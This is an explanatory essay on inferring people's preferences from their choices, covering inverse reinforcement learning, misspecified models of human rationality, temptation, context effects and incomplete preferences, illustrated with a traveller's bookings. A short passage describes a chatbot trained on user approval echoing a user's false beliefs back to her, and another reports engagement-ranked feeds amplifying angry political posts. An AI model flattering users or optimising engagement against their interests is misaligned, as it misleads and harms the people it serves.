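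## Separating what people prefer from the mistakes they make

A stable choice can still be a mistake. Suppose the traveller keeps booking 6 a.m. flights and regretting it when the alarm goes off. She may care more about the cheap fare than she admits, or she may forget each time how bad the last early start was. An assistant should book the next early flight in the first case and avoid it in the second, but her bookings look the same in both.

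A person's choices depend on what she prefers and on how she turns those preferences into choices. We could infer her preferences from her choices if we knew that she always picked the option she liked best, and we could identify her mistakes if we already knew her preferences. Usually we know neither her preferences nor how she chooses, so we can infer one only by assuming something about the other.

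### Boltzmann rationality

AI researchers mostly assume that people choose sensibly apart from random error. This assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is the logit model applied to actions. Researchers use it in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where a program observes what someone does and infers her reward function, which assigns a number to each step she takes. In the form given by Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability that she takes action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to

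exp(*β* *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *Q* is the immediate reward from the action plus the discounted reward that follows if she acts as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter *β* measures how reliably she picks the better action. When *β* is zero she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best action.

For the early flight, *Q* includes the alarm at four. The model therefore assumes that the traveller foresees the alarm and gives it full weight when she books. If she forgets about it every time, the program will infer that she doesn't mind early starts.

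Even a single choice between two tickets has several explanations. The traveller flies on 69% of trips, and each row of this table predicts exactly that:

| Utility of the flight minus that of the train | *β* | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | Usually takes what she likes better, with the normal amount of noise |
| 0.4 | 2 | The same, with half the noise |
| −0.8 | −1 | Usually takes what she likes less |

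The first two rows differ only in scale, and an assistant that acted on either would book the flight, while one that acted on the third would book the train. Observing more of her bookings at other prices wouldn't show which row is right. If she flies less when the fare goes up, that could be because she dislikes paying, as in the first row, or because she likes paying but tends to avoid what she likes, as in the third.

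### Why simpler explanations do not help

The third row is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program can't reject it from behaviour alone, even one that prefers simple explanations.

They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. They then assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

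Armstrong and Mindermann first show that any reward function can fit her behaviour, given the right planner. If the planner ignores the reward function and always produces what she does, then a love of flying and a hatred of it both fit her behaviour perfectly. This is a problem for an AI system that has to act for her. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half the largest possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

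In most of science, the remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Running a planner on a reward function produces her behaviour, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three silly explanations come very close to that minimum:

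- She wants nothing and follows fixed rules.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- She is perfectly anti-rational and wants to avoid everything she does.

Each adds only a few lines of code to a description of her behaviour. Even if the program finds the sensible explanation, with her real preferences and biases, reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner gives another explanation of almost the same length. In that explanation, which is the case in the third row of the table, she wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

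Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. They point out that a sensible explanation must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolates more than the price for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. A person's behaviour contains none of this information. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the silly explanations over the sensible one, and even if it is false, simplicity can't tell the sensible explanation from its mirror image.

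The proof's one technical condition is that operations such as reversing a sign take little code in the chosen programming language, as they do in any ordinary one. The condition is needed because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

Having two theories that always make the same predictions is usually harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that applies the result, notes that no data will ever change their relative probability and that we can use either for prediction. But an assistant also has to decide which ticket to buy for the traveller, and the best ticket depends on which explanation is right.

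People nevertheless work out one another's preferences every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. One such assumption is that people are more likely to choose what they like than what they dislike. This rules out the third row of the table but doesn't settle the case of the early flights, because someone who mostly chooses what she likes can still forget the alarm every time.

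### What remains open when the model is right

Suppose the traveller really is Boltzmann-rational. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited data on her behaviour would not fully determine her reward function, because two kinds of change to that function leave her behaviour the same.

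One is potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel over the course of a journey. Suppose the train journey includes a change at a junction, and she values reward one step later at 96% of the same reward now. A reward function could give her 960 for reaching the junction and take away 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. When she arrives, that later loss counts as 0.96 × 1,000 = 960, so the two cancel.

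The other change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. If the train is late one time in five, a penalty of 8 for arriving late and a bonus of 2 for arriving on time average out to zero.

Neither change affects how she ranks different courses of action, so the gap in our knowledge does no harm if the assistant only has to plan journeys in the same conditions. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit her behaviour would lead to the same result in the intended use. We would learn less from someone who never made an error. Her behaviour would show which action was best in each situation but not how she ranked the others, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person chooses an option less often the worse it is.

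The ambiguity becomes a problem when conditions change. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee identifying even the best action once the discount rate or the effects of actions differ from those in the training data. An extra assumption can remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result from van der Laan and colleagues that the data identify the reward function exactly if some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation. For the traveller this might be staying at home, but the analyst has to assume that staying at home is worth zero to her, because her bookings can't show it.

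### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of how people choose is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error affects the result. Skalse and Abate show that some errors are harmless. An analyst who assumes the wrong positive value of *β*, but gets everything else right, still recovers the correct ranking of all courses of action. If the traveller departs from the Boltzmann formula in some other way but her best action is always her most frequent one, the analyst recovers the best actions, though not the full ranking.

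In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate can also produce a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose that, in the junction example, the analyst assumes the traveller discounts at 96% per step, but the true figure is 95%. The fitted reward function may include the gain of 960 and the loss of 1,000, because they cancel at the assumed rate. At the true rate, the loss is worth only 950, so the train gains a spurious 10 units, which outweighs the flight's lead of 0.8. An assistant that planned with this reward function and the correct discount rate would send her by train every time.

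A mistake about the world can have the same effect. If the train is late one time in ten rather than one in five, the penalty of 8 and the bonus of 2 average to 1.0 instead of zero. This raises the train's value enough to reverse the ranking.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking. Such a reversal matters little when the person is nearly indifferent. A traveller with a utility gap of 0.01 in favour of the flight flies 50.25% of the time, and one with the same gap in favour of the train flies 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point could therefore reverse the inferred preference, but neither traveller would much mind getting the wrong ticket. Skalse and Abate measure error by comparing rankings, without considering how much is at stake, and they accept that a less strict measure might allow weaker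 guarantees.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. For any recorded set of continuous actions, such as joystick movements, they can construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the reward inferred from those actions is far from the true one. But this person is constructed to be unusually likely to take precisely the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to have such a bias.

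Their main result gives a limit on the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

*D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the assumed model, so halving it halves the limit. *c* measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as we move from one candidate reward to another. If *c* is close to zero, the limit is very loose. The limit holds only if behaviour responds to rewards in an orderly way. Roughly, once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

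The researchers tested the idea with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. Its estimates were poor when it assumed near-perfect play, but they improved steadily as the researchers brought its model closer to how people actually played. No small error in the model caused a large error in the estimates.

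Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have, and that nobody has shown how often the orderliness condition holds. The first objection seems to me to explain most of the disagreement. In Lunar Lander the only unknown was the position of the pad, so the program could not add rewards that cancel. The traveller's three weights cannot represent a bonus at the junction either, but a neural network that assigns a separate reward to every step of a journey can. Restricting the possible reward functions therefore helps, but only if the true one is still included. For example, a model with weights only for price, time and carbon cannot represent a traveller's fear of turbulence.

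The software gives no warning when this goes wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when someone doesn't follow the assumed model, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be that person's own. More data would then only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise.

### Modelling the mistakes

One remedy is to include known biases in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30.

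In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small town to find a meal on three occasions, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model includes hyperbolic discounting, so it also allows for the possibility that she set out for the café and gave in when she passed the doughnut shop. It assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café.

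That is only slightly better than even, and it would have been higher if the researchers had assumed beforehand that large random errors were less likely. They also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, who gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret one another, but it can't show that the interpretation is correct, since onlookers might all misread someone who simply likes doughnuts in the same way. The researchers decided that the pull of the nearby shop was a bias and not a preference.

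A rough model of the right bias may be good enough. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), found that assuming Boltzmann rationality for simulated people with other biases made inference much worse. When the model included the right bias but got its strength wrong, inference was often still much better than under the Boltzmann assumption. This is encouraging, because psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong each one is in a given person.

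People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from the behaviour of imperfect people treat that behaviour as fixed. It replaces the usual assumption that people are noisily optimal with a weaker one. The traveller's first few bookings may show only that she had not yet discovered the quiet carriage. In that case, a program that gives them the same weight as her recent bookings will underestimate how much she likes the train.

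A program can try to learn a person's biases, rather than assume them, from tasks where the goal is known. An analyst might pay the traveller to find the cheapest journey for someone else. If she keeps overlooking luggage fees, the analyst has learned something about her planner and can correct for the same error when interpreting her own bookings. Shah and colleagues studied ways of learning biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) and, as Hong and colleagues summarise it, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate likewise report significant practical challenges. The method also assumes that the traveller makes the same mistakes when she spends her own money, which nobody can check without knowing what she wants from her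 own trips.

### Choices that depend on the other options

Some apparent mistakes depend on which options are offered. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, illustrate this with two holidays, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. The travel agent then adds a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee. Nobody picks it, but the share who choose London with coffee rises to 40%. The logit model can't produce this shift, which psychologists call a context effect, because it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option can't raise the share of an existing one. An analyst who fits a logit to each menu will estimate a utility gap between Paris and London of 0.85 from the first and 0.41 from the second, although nobody's taste has changed.

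De Peuter and colleagues assume that people have stable utilities but perceive them only roughly. People estimate how good each option is by combining a noisy impression of its utility with noisy impressions of how it compares with the other options on each attribute. Seeing that London with coffee clearly beats another option is weak evidence that it is good, so they raise their estimate of it slightly.

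They compared this model with the ordinary logit and with the linear context logit, an earlier model in which the weights shift with the average attributes of the menu. They also tested their model combined with the linear context logit. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood on human choices, where lower is better.

| Choices | Logit | Linear context logit | De Peuter and colleagues' model | Combination |
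|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Most compact voting district | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Best-value rental property | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

All three alternatives beat the logit on every dataset, by 1% to 6%. None is best on all of them, and the older context model is best for cars. This matters because the models explain the same shift in choices differently, either by a change in how people perceive the options or by a change in the weights themselves. Models that predict about equally well can therefore differ in what they imply someone would choose if the menu had no influence on her.

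### Evidence beyond the choice itself

Response times offer another kind of evidence, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better for them. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that response times can sometimes reveal a preference without any assumption about how the random errors are distributed. Suppose the traveller picks the flight 69% of the time, always slowly, and the train 31% of the time, almost instantly. The slow choices suggest a slight advantage for the flight and the fast ones a large advantage for the train, so on average she may prefer the train.

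This works only if speed reflects the strength of a preference. She might pick the train quickly because it is at the top of the list or because she is in a hurry. Someone who reliably chose what she liked less would presumably be just as quick when she liked one option much more than the other, so even with response times we still have to assume that people tend to choose what they like.

The most direct method is to ask her which bookings were mistakes. She can report that she forgot the alarm, which no model of her bookings could establish. But her answer is also behaviour, and it has its own errors. If the flight was delayed, she may call a sensible booking a mistake because it turned out badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on details as minor as the order of the questions. To use her answers, we have to assume that they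 are more reliable than her original choices.

An AI system that talks to her can also influence the verdict. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises standard training for treating the user as all-knowing, when she may hold false beliefs and learn more readily from feedback that she likes. A chatbot trained on her approval may then repeat her assumptions back to her. If she wrongly believes that the trains are always late and the assistant agrees, she will keep flying and see no mistake to report. The paper asks whether behaviour can identify a user's bias at all, which earlier work on known biases had left aside.

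### Discarding suspect choices

Economists have the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a solution that tries to avoid guessing at hidden utilities. Their criterion ranks one option above another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between them depends on the circumstances, the criterion leaves them unranked. An analyst may first discard choices where there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood what was on offer.

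Suppose the traveller uses two booking sites that sell the same train, flight and coach tickets. She always takes the train when she uses the site that prints the emissions in large type beside the price, and always flies when she uses the one that puts them in a footnote. She never buys the coach ticket. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks the coach below both the train and the flight, but does not rank the train and the flight against each other.

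Suppose we ask her, after she has used the second site, how much carbon dioxide the flight produces. She answers 25 kilograms, but the true figure is 150. This is good evidence that she had a false belief when she chose. We can discard her bookings from that site, and in the rest she prefers the train. She would probably agree that she had made a mistake.

But she might give the right figure after using either site. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that in such cases there may be nothing to correct. They say much of behavioural economics pictures a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices, so that removing the distortions would reveal the agent's true preferences. They see no good psychological evidence for such an agent. Even with perfect information, memory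 and attention, the traveller might care more about the climate when the number is in front of her, because seeing it changes how she feels without causing any error of reasoning.

Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they never assumed an inner agent and that they are right to leave the two tickets unranked. That seems right unless they discard one site's bookings to get a ranking. They would then need a reason to trust the other site more, and her choices don't provide one. Someone could argue that the footnote hides a relevant fact, or that the large type pressures her. The objection is stronger against De Peuter and colleagues, whose model assumes stable utilities and would estimate them even if she had none.

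The criterion is also very strict when choices are noisy. If a traveller flies on 69% of trips and takes the train on the rest, she has chosen each when the other was available, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. To rank them, an analyst would have to treat some of those trips as errors, which again requires a model of how she chooses.

An assistant can safely rule out the coach from the evidence of the two sites. If she was misinformed about the emissions, it can correct her and see what she books. If she wasn't, it has to ask her which ticket she wants, and it should present the question in more than one way, because showing the emissions in large type may only reproduce her choice on the first site.

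## Handling conflicting desires within one person

The traveller can know every price and emission figure, make no mistakes, and still want incompatible things. An assistant that treats all such conflicts as errors will sometimes correct a choice she was happy with, so it first needs to identify what kind of conflict she has.

### Four conflicts that look alike

Suppose a traveller flies on about half of her trips and takes the train on the rest. She may care about both her time and the climate, so her choice depends on the details of each ticket. She may plan to take the train but give in to the quicker flight when she is tired. She may love flying and wish that she didn't. Or the two journeys may be good in such different ways that she can't rank them, and she picks one only because she has to travel.

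| Conflict | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Trade-off between goods | Her choices respond steadily to prices and times whenever she makes them, and she wouldn't pay to have either ticket removed |
| Temptation against a plan | Her choice depends on when she makes it, and in advance she would pay to have the flight removed |
| A desire she wishes she lacked | She would want to lose the desire even if she could never act on it |
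| Options she cannot rank | A modest discount on either ticket doesn't settle the matter, though she always takes the cheaper of two identical tickets |

Ordinary bookings contain little of this evidence. To collect it, an analyst has to let the buyer choose which tickets she will be offered later, ask what she thinks of her own desires, or change one ticket slightly and see whether that determines her choice.

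One person can have several of these conflicts at once, or just one. A dieter may be glad she enjoys cake and want only to avoid it until summer. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Ryan, who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury and wishes he did. Nothing tempts Ryan, and taking options away from him wouldn't help. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, a term from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work.

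### What a pooled estimate hides

Suppose the traveller books the flight 90% of the time late at night and 30% of the time when she plans ahead. An analyst who has equal numbers of both bookings, and ignores the hour, sees her fly on 60% of trips:

| Bookings | Share of flights | Utility of the flight minus that of the train |
|---|---|---|
| Late at night | 90% | 2.20 |
| Planned ahead | 30% | −0.85 |
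| Pooled | 60% | 0.41 |

The pooled model is wrong by 30 percentage points in both situations. An assistant that used it would book the flight every time, even when she usually prefers the train. The estimate also depends on how often each situation arises. If only a fifth of her bookings were late ones, she would fly on 42% of trips and the pooled gap would be −0.32. The assistant would then switch to the train, although her behaviour in each situation hadn't changed.

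Adding the time of booking to the model fixes the predictions. The difference between the two gaps is 3.04. At her usual weight of 0.02 per euro, this has the same effect as cutting the flight's price by 152 euros when she books at night. But the analyst should check that the trips are comparable. If she books late mainly when a client calls an urgent meeting, speed is worth more on those trips, and the difference is an ordinary trade-off.

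The same problem affects people who rate AI outputs. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of doctors whose prescribing changes through the day as they tire. A system that weights all their decisions equally learns the effects of fatigue as preferences. The chapter suggests including the rater's state in the model as a hidden variable. We have good reason to trust the doctors' rested state, since they are trying to cure the same illnesses all day, but it is less obvious which of the traveller's two states an assistant should follow.

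### Noise around one utility function

In *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) used influence diagrams, graphs that combine a person's probabilities for uncertain facts with her utilities for outcomes. Earlier methods looked for a utility function under which every observed choice was the best available. If the traveller flies on Monday and takes the train on Tuesday in identical conditions, such a function must give the two journeys equal utility. After enough reversals, the only function that fits all her choices gives every outcome the same utility, so it can't help choose a ticket.

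Nielsen and Jensen interpreted inconsistent choices as random deviations from one true utility function. One of their two algorithms learns from a whole set of observations at once, while the other updates as new observations arrive and suits people whose preferences change over time. Muehlhauser and Helm credit them with the first computationally tractable algorithms for inconsistent behaviour, but the idea is older. *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model*, published in 1984, used maximum likelihood to fit a logistic model to inconsistent choices.

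Treating deviations as random error is right for a traveller who sometimes misreads a departure time, but wrong when something predicts the deviations. If she flew on 18 of 20 late bookings and 6 of 20 planned ones, a constant 60% rate of flying would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. The updating algorithm probably wouldn't help much either, because its estimate follows her latest choices, and those switch back and forth within a week rather than shifting over a year.

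### A hidden utility function in the brain

Muehlhauser and Helm propose a different explanation for the deviations. They distinguish two ways the brain assigns values to actions. Model-free valuation relies on what has worked before, as in a habit. Model-based valuation uses a mental picture of what each action leads to, as in planning a route. They suggest that the model-based system may contain something like a "hidden" utility function, which is more consistent than behaviour but often overruled by habits. If so, researchers could use neuroscience to predict when habits take over and infer the utility function from the remaining choices, or could read it directly from the brain.

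At the time there was good evidence for both kinds of valuation. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) had found that people used some of both in a two-stage task. Each first choice usually leads to one screen and occasionally to another, and the participant can win money on either screen. If she wins after an unusual transition, a habit learner would repeat the same first choice because a win followed it, whereas a planner would switch to the other first choice because it usually leads to the screen where she won.

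The division now looks less clean. Daw and colleagues themselves found signals of both kinds in the ventral striatum, a region that many researchers had linked only to model-free learning. When Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) gave participants better instructions for the two-stage task, the participants' choices looked almost entirely model-based. They argue that people who plan carefully from a mistaken understanding of the task can look as if they are mixing planning with habit. Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn (2020) warn against sorting behaviour into these two categories, because memory, attention and other processes contribute to both.

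Even a cleaner division between the two systems would not give Muehlhauser and Helm what they need. In the standard theory, the systems differ in how they predict reward, and both may be pursuing the same reward. Someone craving cigarettes can plan an elaborate trip to the only open shop. The traveller who compares six airlines at midnight is also planning, in service of the desire she regrets. Muehlhauser and Helm also report that the brain usually encodes value relative to a shifting reference point, such as what a person is looking at or already owns, which makes a stable utility function less likely in either system. They present their idea as a possibility and a preliminary step, and it seems to be no more than that. It also assumes a rational agent beneath the distortions, which is what critics of preference purification object to.

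### Two systems on one platform

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model social media users as divided in a similar way. A forward-looking System 2 decides whether to open the platform, but an impulsive System 1 can keep the user scrolling after System 2 would have stopped.

A simplified version shows how this misleads a platform. Suppose the traveller opens an app to read a message worth 3 units to her, and the time she loses on each post she scrolls past is worth 0.5. After each post, she keeps scrolling with probability *p*, so she sees 1/(1 − *p*) posts on average.

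| *p* | Posts per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −2.0 |

As the posts become harder to resist, the platform records more engagement while she gets less from each visit. At 0.9 she is better off deleting the app, which reduces her engagement to zero. Better posts can also keep her scrolling for longer, so time on the app doesn't show whether the posts are better or just harder to resist. Her decision whether to return after a few days away is better evidence, because System 2 has more influence on it.

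Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what an engagement-based algorithm selects with what people say they want. In February 2023 they showed about 800 Twitter users posts the platform's algorithm had picked for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, against 52% of the most recent posts, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38%. Users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but they did not prefer its political ones.

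So engagement was a fair guide to what people said they wanted in all but one part of the feed, where it was a poor guide. The researchers also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences. That reduced anger and hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended to ask for fewer posts from the other side. On reflection, some of those users might want to hear from their opponents more than either their clicks or their answers suggest. The study measured one-off reactions to single posts, so it can't show how satisfied people would be after months with either feed.

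### Temptation and the choice of menu

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, found a way to detect temptation from choices alone. They look at which menu a person chooses today, knowing she will pick something from it later. For someone with ordinary preferences, an extra option never makes a menu worse, since she can ignore it. But a person who expects to be tempted may prefer a menu without the extra option.

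Their model gives each option two numbers. *u* is its value by the standards she plans with, and *v* is how tempting it is. The value of menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max over *x* in *A* of [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max over *y* in *A* of *v*(*y*)

The first term determines what she will pick. The second subtracts the strongest temptation on the menu, so she pays a cost whenever she resists it. Suppose *u* is 5 for the train and 3 for the flight, and the train isn't tempting at all:

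| Menu | Flight mildly tempting (*v* = 1) | Flight very tempting (*v* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Train only | 5 | 5 |
| Flight only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4, and she takes the train | 3, and she takes the flight |

In the middle column she takes the train, and her booking looks the same as that of someone who was never tempted. Only her choice between menus shows that resisting the flight left her 1 unit worse off. The model assumes set betweenness, which means that if she likes one menu at least as much as another, she ranks the two combined somewhere between them. Temptation can therefore make the combined menu worse than the better of its two parts, but never worse than both.

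People choose shorter menus in practice. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their own use. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet those offered the app cut their use of social media and similar apps by 16% over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but that figure depends on a model that treats people's plans as the measure of what they really want. The 16% reduction shows, without relying on that model, that many of them wanted some protection from their later choices.

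A lack of interest in limits is harder to interpret. The traveller might refuse to lock herself out of late-night flights because she isn't tempted, because she wrongly expects to resist, or because she might need to fly at once if a relative fell ill.

### Options she cannot rank

All these models assume that, in any given state, she either prefers one option or finds the two equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a suitable example, in which a person must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country where she would have financial security but no political freedom.

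Suppose she ranks neither life above the other, and we then add 20 euros a month to the income she would have abroad. This improves the life abroad, so if the two lives had been exactly equal, leaving would now be better than staying. But for most people in her position, the extra money wouldn't settle the choice. So the two lives weren't equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them. Chang concludes that options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Other philosophers say that such options are incomparable. On either view, the person has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

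Alternatively, she may have a definite ranking that she doesn't know, and 20 euros is too little to reveal it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from how often she chooses each option. In a logit model with the traveller's weights, a 10-euro discount on one of two equally good tickets raises its share of choices only from 50% to 55%. Detecting that increase would take several hundred choices, but people emigrate only once or twice in their lives.

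Researchers can also distinguish indifference from a gap in someone's preferences by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent might happily let a coin decide, but she should stop wanting the coin once one option is slightly better. Someone with a gap might still want the coin across a range of improvements to either option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences. The debate about hidden rankings continues, but an assistant can't use a ranking that neither it nor the person can find, so in practice it needs some way to represent the gap.

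### Writing down preferences with gaps

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe a compact format called a conditional preference network. For each attribute, the user names the other attributes that affect her preference about it (its parents), then ranks its values for every combination of the parents' values. Each ranking applies only when all other attributes are equal.

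In their example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements rank all four dinners:

1. Fish soup with white wine
2. Fish soup with red wine
3. Vegetable soup with red wine
4. Vegetable soup with white wine

The second line may surprise her, since it ranks fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right one. Both dinners come with red wine, so her statement about soup applies. If she didn't mean that, her preference about soup also depends on the wine, and the network needs another link.

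Other statements leave some options unranked. Suppose the traveller prefers the train to the flight, and prefers arriving the evening before a meeting to arriving that morning, all else being equal in each case. A train that arrives the evening before is best, and a flight that arrives that morning is worst. But these preferences don't rank a train that arrives in the morning against a flight that arrives the evening before, because each is better in one respect.

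Brafman and Domshlak's *Preference Handling* explains that a program can quickly find the best outcome in such a network if no attribute depends on itself through a loop. The program goes through the attributes in order, parents first, and picks the preferred value of each, so it doesn't have to search every combination. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder, because the program may need to find a long chain of single changes, each an improvement, that leads from one to the other. For some networks this problem is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known. Sorting a list of outcomes is comparatively easy, because the program has more freedom in where it places pairs that the statements don't rank.

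Brafman and Domshlak use incomplete rankings because casual users won't supply enough information for complete ones. A gap in the network may therefore mean only that nobody asked the user about that preference. If the traveller would immediately say that she prefers the evening flight, the assistant only needs to ask her, and the gap doesn't reflect a deep conflict between her values.

Numerical utilities can also leave some options unranked. A vector utility keeps separate scores and ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. With the traveller's original weights, the flight scores −4.2 for price and time together and −0.6 for carbon, while the train scores −5.5 and −0.1, so neither ranks above the other. This rule is too cautious on its own, because it would also leave two flights unranked if one saved three hours but emitted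 one more gram of carbon dioxide.

An interval utility gives each option a lowest and a highest value and ranks two options only if their intervals don't overlap. Suppose a train ticket's utility lies between 4 and 7, and a 10-euro discount adds 0.2, so the discounted ticket's utility lies between 4.2 and 7.2. The intervals overlap, so the program can't rank the cheaper ticket higher unless it also records that the two values rise and fall together.

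Using a set of weights avoids both problems. Suppose the traveller considers any weight on carbon from 0.006 to 0.014 per kilogram reasonable, and we rank one ticket above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. The flight's lead then falls from 0.55 at the lowest weight to −0.45 at the highest, so the tickets are unranked. A 10-euro discount on the train leaves them unranked, just as in Chang's argument. A train discount of more than 27.50 euros ranks the train higher, while a flight discount of more than 22.50 euros ranks the flight higher. The discounted train always ranks above the same train at full price, as it should. But the traveller still has to choose the ends of the range, and she may find 0.006 as hard to justify as a single weight.

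Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages, which allows for gaps in a person's ranking of her options. She first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, then weighs the values against each other where she can, and finally chooses from whatever ranking results. Standard RLHF cannot represent these gaps. A rater who is torn between an honest answer and a kind one will probably mark a tie, and the reward model then treats the two answers as equally good. It will predict that she prefers a slightly kinder version of the kind answer to the honest one, when she may be just as torn as before.

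### Acting when nothing ranks the options

A system that finds a gap in a person's preferences still has to decide what to do. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley lists several possible responses, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, and searching for another option that is clearly better. He calls none of them ideal. For the traveller's assistant, searching is a sensible first step, because finding a cheaper train would solve the problem. Doing nothing is a bad policy when fares rise every day. Asking helps if the gap comes from missing information, but if she really can't rank the tickets, repeated questions will only annoy her.

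Eckersley also describes a different kind of uncertainty, in which the system assigns, say, a 70% probability to one option being better. This kind suits someone who has a ranking the system hasn't learned yet. If an assistant used it for someone who is torn, it would keep gathering evidence about a ranking she doesn't have.

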